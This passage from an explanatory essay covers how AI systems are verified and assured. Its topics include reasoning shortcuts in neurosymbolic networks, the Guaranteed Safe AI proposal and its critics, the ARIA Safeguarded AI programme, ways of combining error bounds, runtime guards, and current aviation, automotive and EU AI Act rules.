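These remedies often work only in combination. In one test, where the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, no single remedy was enough. Marconato and colleagues then combined labels for some concepts with a penalty for using some digits much more often than others. This raised the concept score of the logic language DeepProbLog from almost 0 to 88. A system that applied its rules through fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, reached 99, but a network trained with the semantic loss reached only 42.

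Engineers who can't remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it by training several networks that all give the right answers and looking for symbols on which the networks disagree. If one network identifies the 0s and 1s correctly and another swaps them, their average gives each digit a probability of 50%. This shows that the training data doesn't determine the correct reading and that labels would help, though it doesn't show which network is correct.

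The 2025 overview lists many such methods and concludes that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require significant labelling is still an open problem. Its account of the theory implies that a new neurosymbolic architecture won't solve the problem by itself, because the rules may allow more than one reading.

### Can we verify a network and its rules together?

The PNNL attacks may have missed some harmful changes. To rule these out, a proof would have to cover both the network and its rules. Checking each reading separately can be stricter than necessary, because a reading can change without affecting the decision.

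Suppose a verifier proves that, for any change to a picture within a small limit, the network's probability for a pedestrian stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and its probability for a red light stays between 0.2 and 0.6. The red-light reading isn't robust, since it can fall on either side of 0.5. But if the program treats the two readings as independent, the probability of at least one reason to stop is at least 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. A car that stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.5 will therefore stop under every such change.

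The overview by Marconato and colleagues cites Manginas and colleagues (2025) on this kind of verification, which carries bounds through the network and then through the logic. The bounds can be wider than necessary, as they can for a network alone.

A reasoning shortcut can make such a proof misleading. We might prove that an ambulance stops whenever its network labels something a pedestrian, but if the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance may not stop for them.

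## What would verifiable confidence in a whole deployed system require?

A proof about an ambulance's network and rules doesn't cover its brakes, a wet road or a cyclist who swerves. People who share the road with the ambulance need a claim about how it will behave there, and supporting that claim takes evidence about every part of the system and its surroundings.

### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

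Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

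Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a tank of chemicals and makes one decision a minute. The specification is that the liquid never gets hotter than 50°C. In the world model, a minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 2°C, and the temperature never rises while the heater is off. A small program lets the AI use the heater only when the thermometer reads 48°C or less. If the liquid starts below 50°C, it can never exceed 50°C, because a minute of heating from 48°C reaches 50°C at most, and above 48°C the heater stays off.

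The program's guarantee, like a shield's, holds no matter which network makes the decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each of the three parts by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
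| Safety specification | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties | A formal statement of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down which pictures contain a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep a certain distance from every person. The car still has to locate people to meet that requirement.

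### Does the world model have to be complete?

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already argued that nobody can be certain that a general-purpose agent will behave well in the physical world. One of his arguments is that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it always follows a given set of rules. This argument is related to the diagonal argument about hallucination and has the same weakness, because it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent, and designers can choose to build an agent they can prove things about.

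Jilk's argument about consequences is harder to answer. People care about outcomes, so whoever writes the rules has to work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and he says this takes a complete model of the world. Physics can't predict chaotic systems far ahead, and psychology does much worse with people. A designer who writes the rule "never kill a human" can list weapons and poisons, but the list will always be incomplete, and an agent that gains from killing will find a method that isn't on it. Changing the rule to "do not cause a human's death" would require someone to define "cause".

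Jilk also shows that a valid proof can be worthless. Suppose an agent contains a component that reports every decision as "good". We could easily prove that it does this, but we would learn nothing from the proof about what the agent does.

Later critics object to the three-part design itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely.

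Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. The tank's model only gives a limit on how fast the temperature can rise, not a prediction of the temperature. If the real heater adds between 0.9°C and 1.3°C a minute, the model is imprecise, but the proof is still valid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

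This approach reduces performance. The program stops the heater at 48°C even though it could safely run up to 48.7°C. The loss can be much greater when people are involved. A car's world model could avoid predicting pedestrians' behaviour by allowing for each of them to walk in any direction at any normal speed. But a car that had to be safe in every such case might hardly move in a crowded street.

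I think this reply succeeds for narrow uses, and Jilk accepts that limited verification can help in a "narrow and regulated domain". But the mathematics can't show whether the model accounts for everything. If a technician fits a stronger heater that adds 4°C a minute, the proof will look the same but the tank will overheat. The specification can also omit a danger. If the chemicals give off a poisonous gas at 45°C, the system can meet its specification and still kill someone.

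The dispute about machines that make DNA to order shows the trade-off between how much a safety requirement covers and how hard it is to verify. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that what these machines make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests an easier test, whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell. This test covers much less than "safe for humans", since a gene for a poison would need a different rule, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The post acknowledges that the larger system it describes is beyond current capabilities.

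Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world it acts in can be modelled accurately. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside an opaque network that no auditor could read. They admit that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret.

The approach suits power grids and supply chains better than language models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach isn't promising for building safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

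### What progress has there been since 2024?

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

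The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, his successor Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

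The programme will now focus first on cybersecurity, where formal verification has a good precedent. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers while running on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. Critics such as Dickson also object least to verifying software, because a program's specification can refer to the program alone. ARIA said it made the change because of the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the change isn't evidence that world models failed. But the programme has yet to show that world models work for complicated physical systems.

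*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out the goal of learning world models from data while still being able to prove things about them. It cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original, but it is a vision for future research. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because mistakes in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. These mistakes can also persist when the system learns from the results.

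### How do guarantees combine?

Suppose the proof about the tank contains no mistakes. It still assumes that the thermometer is right, that the world model is right and that the specification covers every danger. An accident can happen only if at least one of these assumptions fails, so

P(accident) ≤ P(sensing is wrong) + P(model or specification is wrong)

Adding the error rates of a system's parts gives an upper limit on its failure rate even if the errors are related, because counting an overlap twice can only raise the limit. If sensing is wrong in 1 run out of 1,000, even a perfect proof can't bring the limit below 1 in 1,000. The real accident rate may be lower, since some errors are harmless, such as a thermometer reading 31°C instead of 30°C, but the proof doesn't establish that the rate is lower.

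If doubts about the model and specification add 0.2 in 1,000, the limit is 1.2 in 1,000. A thermometer that fails a tenth as often would reduce the limit to 0.3 in 1,000, but a better proof wouldn't change it.

The chance of at least one sensor fault grows with the number of runs. A thermometer with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in each run has a 63% chance of being wrong at least once in 1,000 runs. The chance that a specification is incomplete doesn't grow this way, because any omission is there from the first run. But if something is missing, every tank is at risk in every factory that uses the specification.

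The error limit for each component needs its own evidence. By the rule of three, 3,000 thermometer runs without a sensing error support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the model's limit also has 95% confidence, we can guarantee only 90% confidence that both limits hold. Raising each to 97.5% restores the overall 95%, which takes about 3,700 error-free runs for the thermometer.

Long periods of use are harder to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the probability of a world model being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof based on it holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a tank modelled in one-minute steps, with an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.4% for an hour but only about 36% for a week. They suggest verifying the system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes again. This helps only if somebody notices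 an error in the model and corrects it before it does harm, because repeating the verification every hour doesn't by itself reduce the number of errors in a week.

Backup components can make the limit much lower, but only if they fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's programs did not. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. If heavy spray from a truck hides 1 obstacle in 10,000 from both, they will both miss an obstacle at least 100 times as often.

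Some researchers want software to combine such evidence automatically. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype in which each safety claim is a record containing a measurement, the conditions under which it applies, and a digital fingerprint that ties it to one version of a model. The system blocks a release if a required claim is missing or too weak. This design is a good way to stop a company from reusing old evidence for a new version.

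The rules for combining the claims need more justification. Zhao gives the example of two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. If each score is the share of attacked pictures that a model labels correctly, and the models fail on different pictures, both are right on only 40%. On the other 60%, the result depends on how the system settles disagreements, so the pair could score as low as 0.4.

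### What does an assurance case contain?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tank, the main claim might be that it will overheat in at most 2 runs out of 1,000. That claim would rest on narrower claims about the thermometer (supported by calibration records), the heater (measurements), the screening program (a proof) and the staff (training records). A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. For example, the thermometer might sit next to the cold-water inlet and read too low.

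Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, distinguish two ways to justify confidence in a system with learned components. On the "trustworthiness" view, engineers can gain some assurance about the learned component itself by testing it, analysing it or restricting what it does. On the "dependability" view, people who assure a critical system must understand almost completely how it works. Nobody understands a large network that well, so the assurance has to come from the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views but concentrate on the second.

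Waymo's case combines elements of both, since it relies on crash statistics as well as on safeguards around the learned components.

### Can a simple guard protect a complicated system?

Engineers can build a guard by traditional methods and prove that it checks every planned action correctly. In a self-driving car, however, the guard usually checks actions against a picture of the surroundings that neural networks have produced, so it cannot account for a pedestrian the networks have missed.

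Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a guard with its own simple sensor. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar and the physics of braking. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake suddenly when it doesn't need to, which can cause the car behind to crash into it.

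A third system, placed between the driving software and the emergency brake, is meant to make emergency stops rarer. Suppose the driving software identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle and stop the car hard at the last moment. The middle system, which also uses machine learning but builds a simpler picture of the road, could change lanes earlier as a precaution. It doesn't have to guarantee safety, because the emergency brake is there to do that.

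Suppose the driving software creates a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles, and the emergency brake fails in 1% of them. That makes one crash per million miles. If the middle system resolves nine tenths of the dangerous situations, we might expect one crash per 10 million miles. But if it resolves the easy nine tenths, and the brake's failures all occur in the hard tenth, there will still be one crash per million miles. Systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case.

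A monitor can also check the world model while the system runs. If the tank's temperature rises by 3°C in a minute, the model must be wrong, so the monitor switches control to a simple fallback that turns off the heater. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that uses this idea to keep proofs short. The verifier only has to show that, whatever the advanced controller does in the next step or two, the fallback can still keep the system safe afterward.

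The fallback needs assurance too. For example, turning off the heater won't cool the tank if the building is on fire. Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for a self-driving car therefore includes a smaller set of safety rules for unexpected conditions and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

Guards are harder to design for language models because developers don't know what people will use the models for and so can't list the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to check outputs against an external model is sound, and it is most practical when the output is code or a design that a separate program can test. But their conclusion that language models have no world model at all and are "completely unpredictable" is too strong, given the street map inside Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model.

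### What do authorities accept now?

Aviation rules traditionally require engineers to trace each part of the software to a requirement. A neural network's weights don't correspond to individual requirements, so SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee writes standards for aircraft systems, describe a gap in the current approach to certification. A network with fixed weights can give the same output every time on suitable hardware and still be wrong in ways nobody has found. Non-determinism therefore isn't the main difficulty, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page attributes the problem to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

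The committee has been drafting ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In 2025, committee members' slides listed June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE's page listed 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. When EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities in September, it still relied on this proposal and on a proposed new edition of its guidance.

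EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", evidence that developers have controlled the data and training, and that the trained model performs well enough in its intended conditions. It commissioned a two-year research project to find concrete ways to demonstrate this. A regulator that accepts such evidence is moving towards the trustworthiness view.

Car makers use several standards together. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a person in a costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI and calls for an assurance argument about it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is more cautious and recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four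 safety levels.

The EU's AI Act applies to many more industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a proof.

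These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Aircraft are a special case because the Act's requirements apply to them through aviation rules such as those EASA has proposed.

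A declared accuracy figure provides the claim needed for verifiable confidence, a stated purpose provides its assumptions, and technical documentation provides the evidence. Independent checking is less certain because, for most of the listed uses, the Act lets providers assess their own systems before selling them, although the authorities can demand the documentation later.
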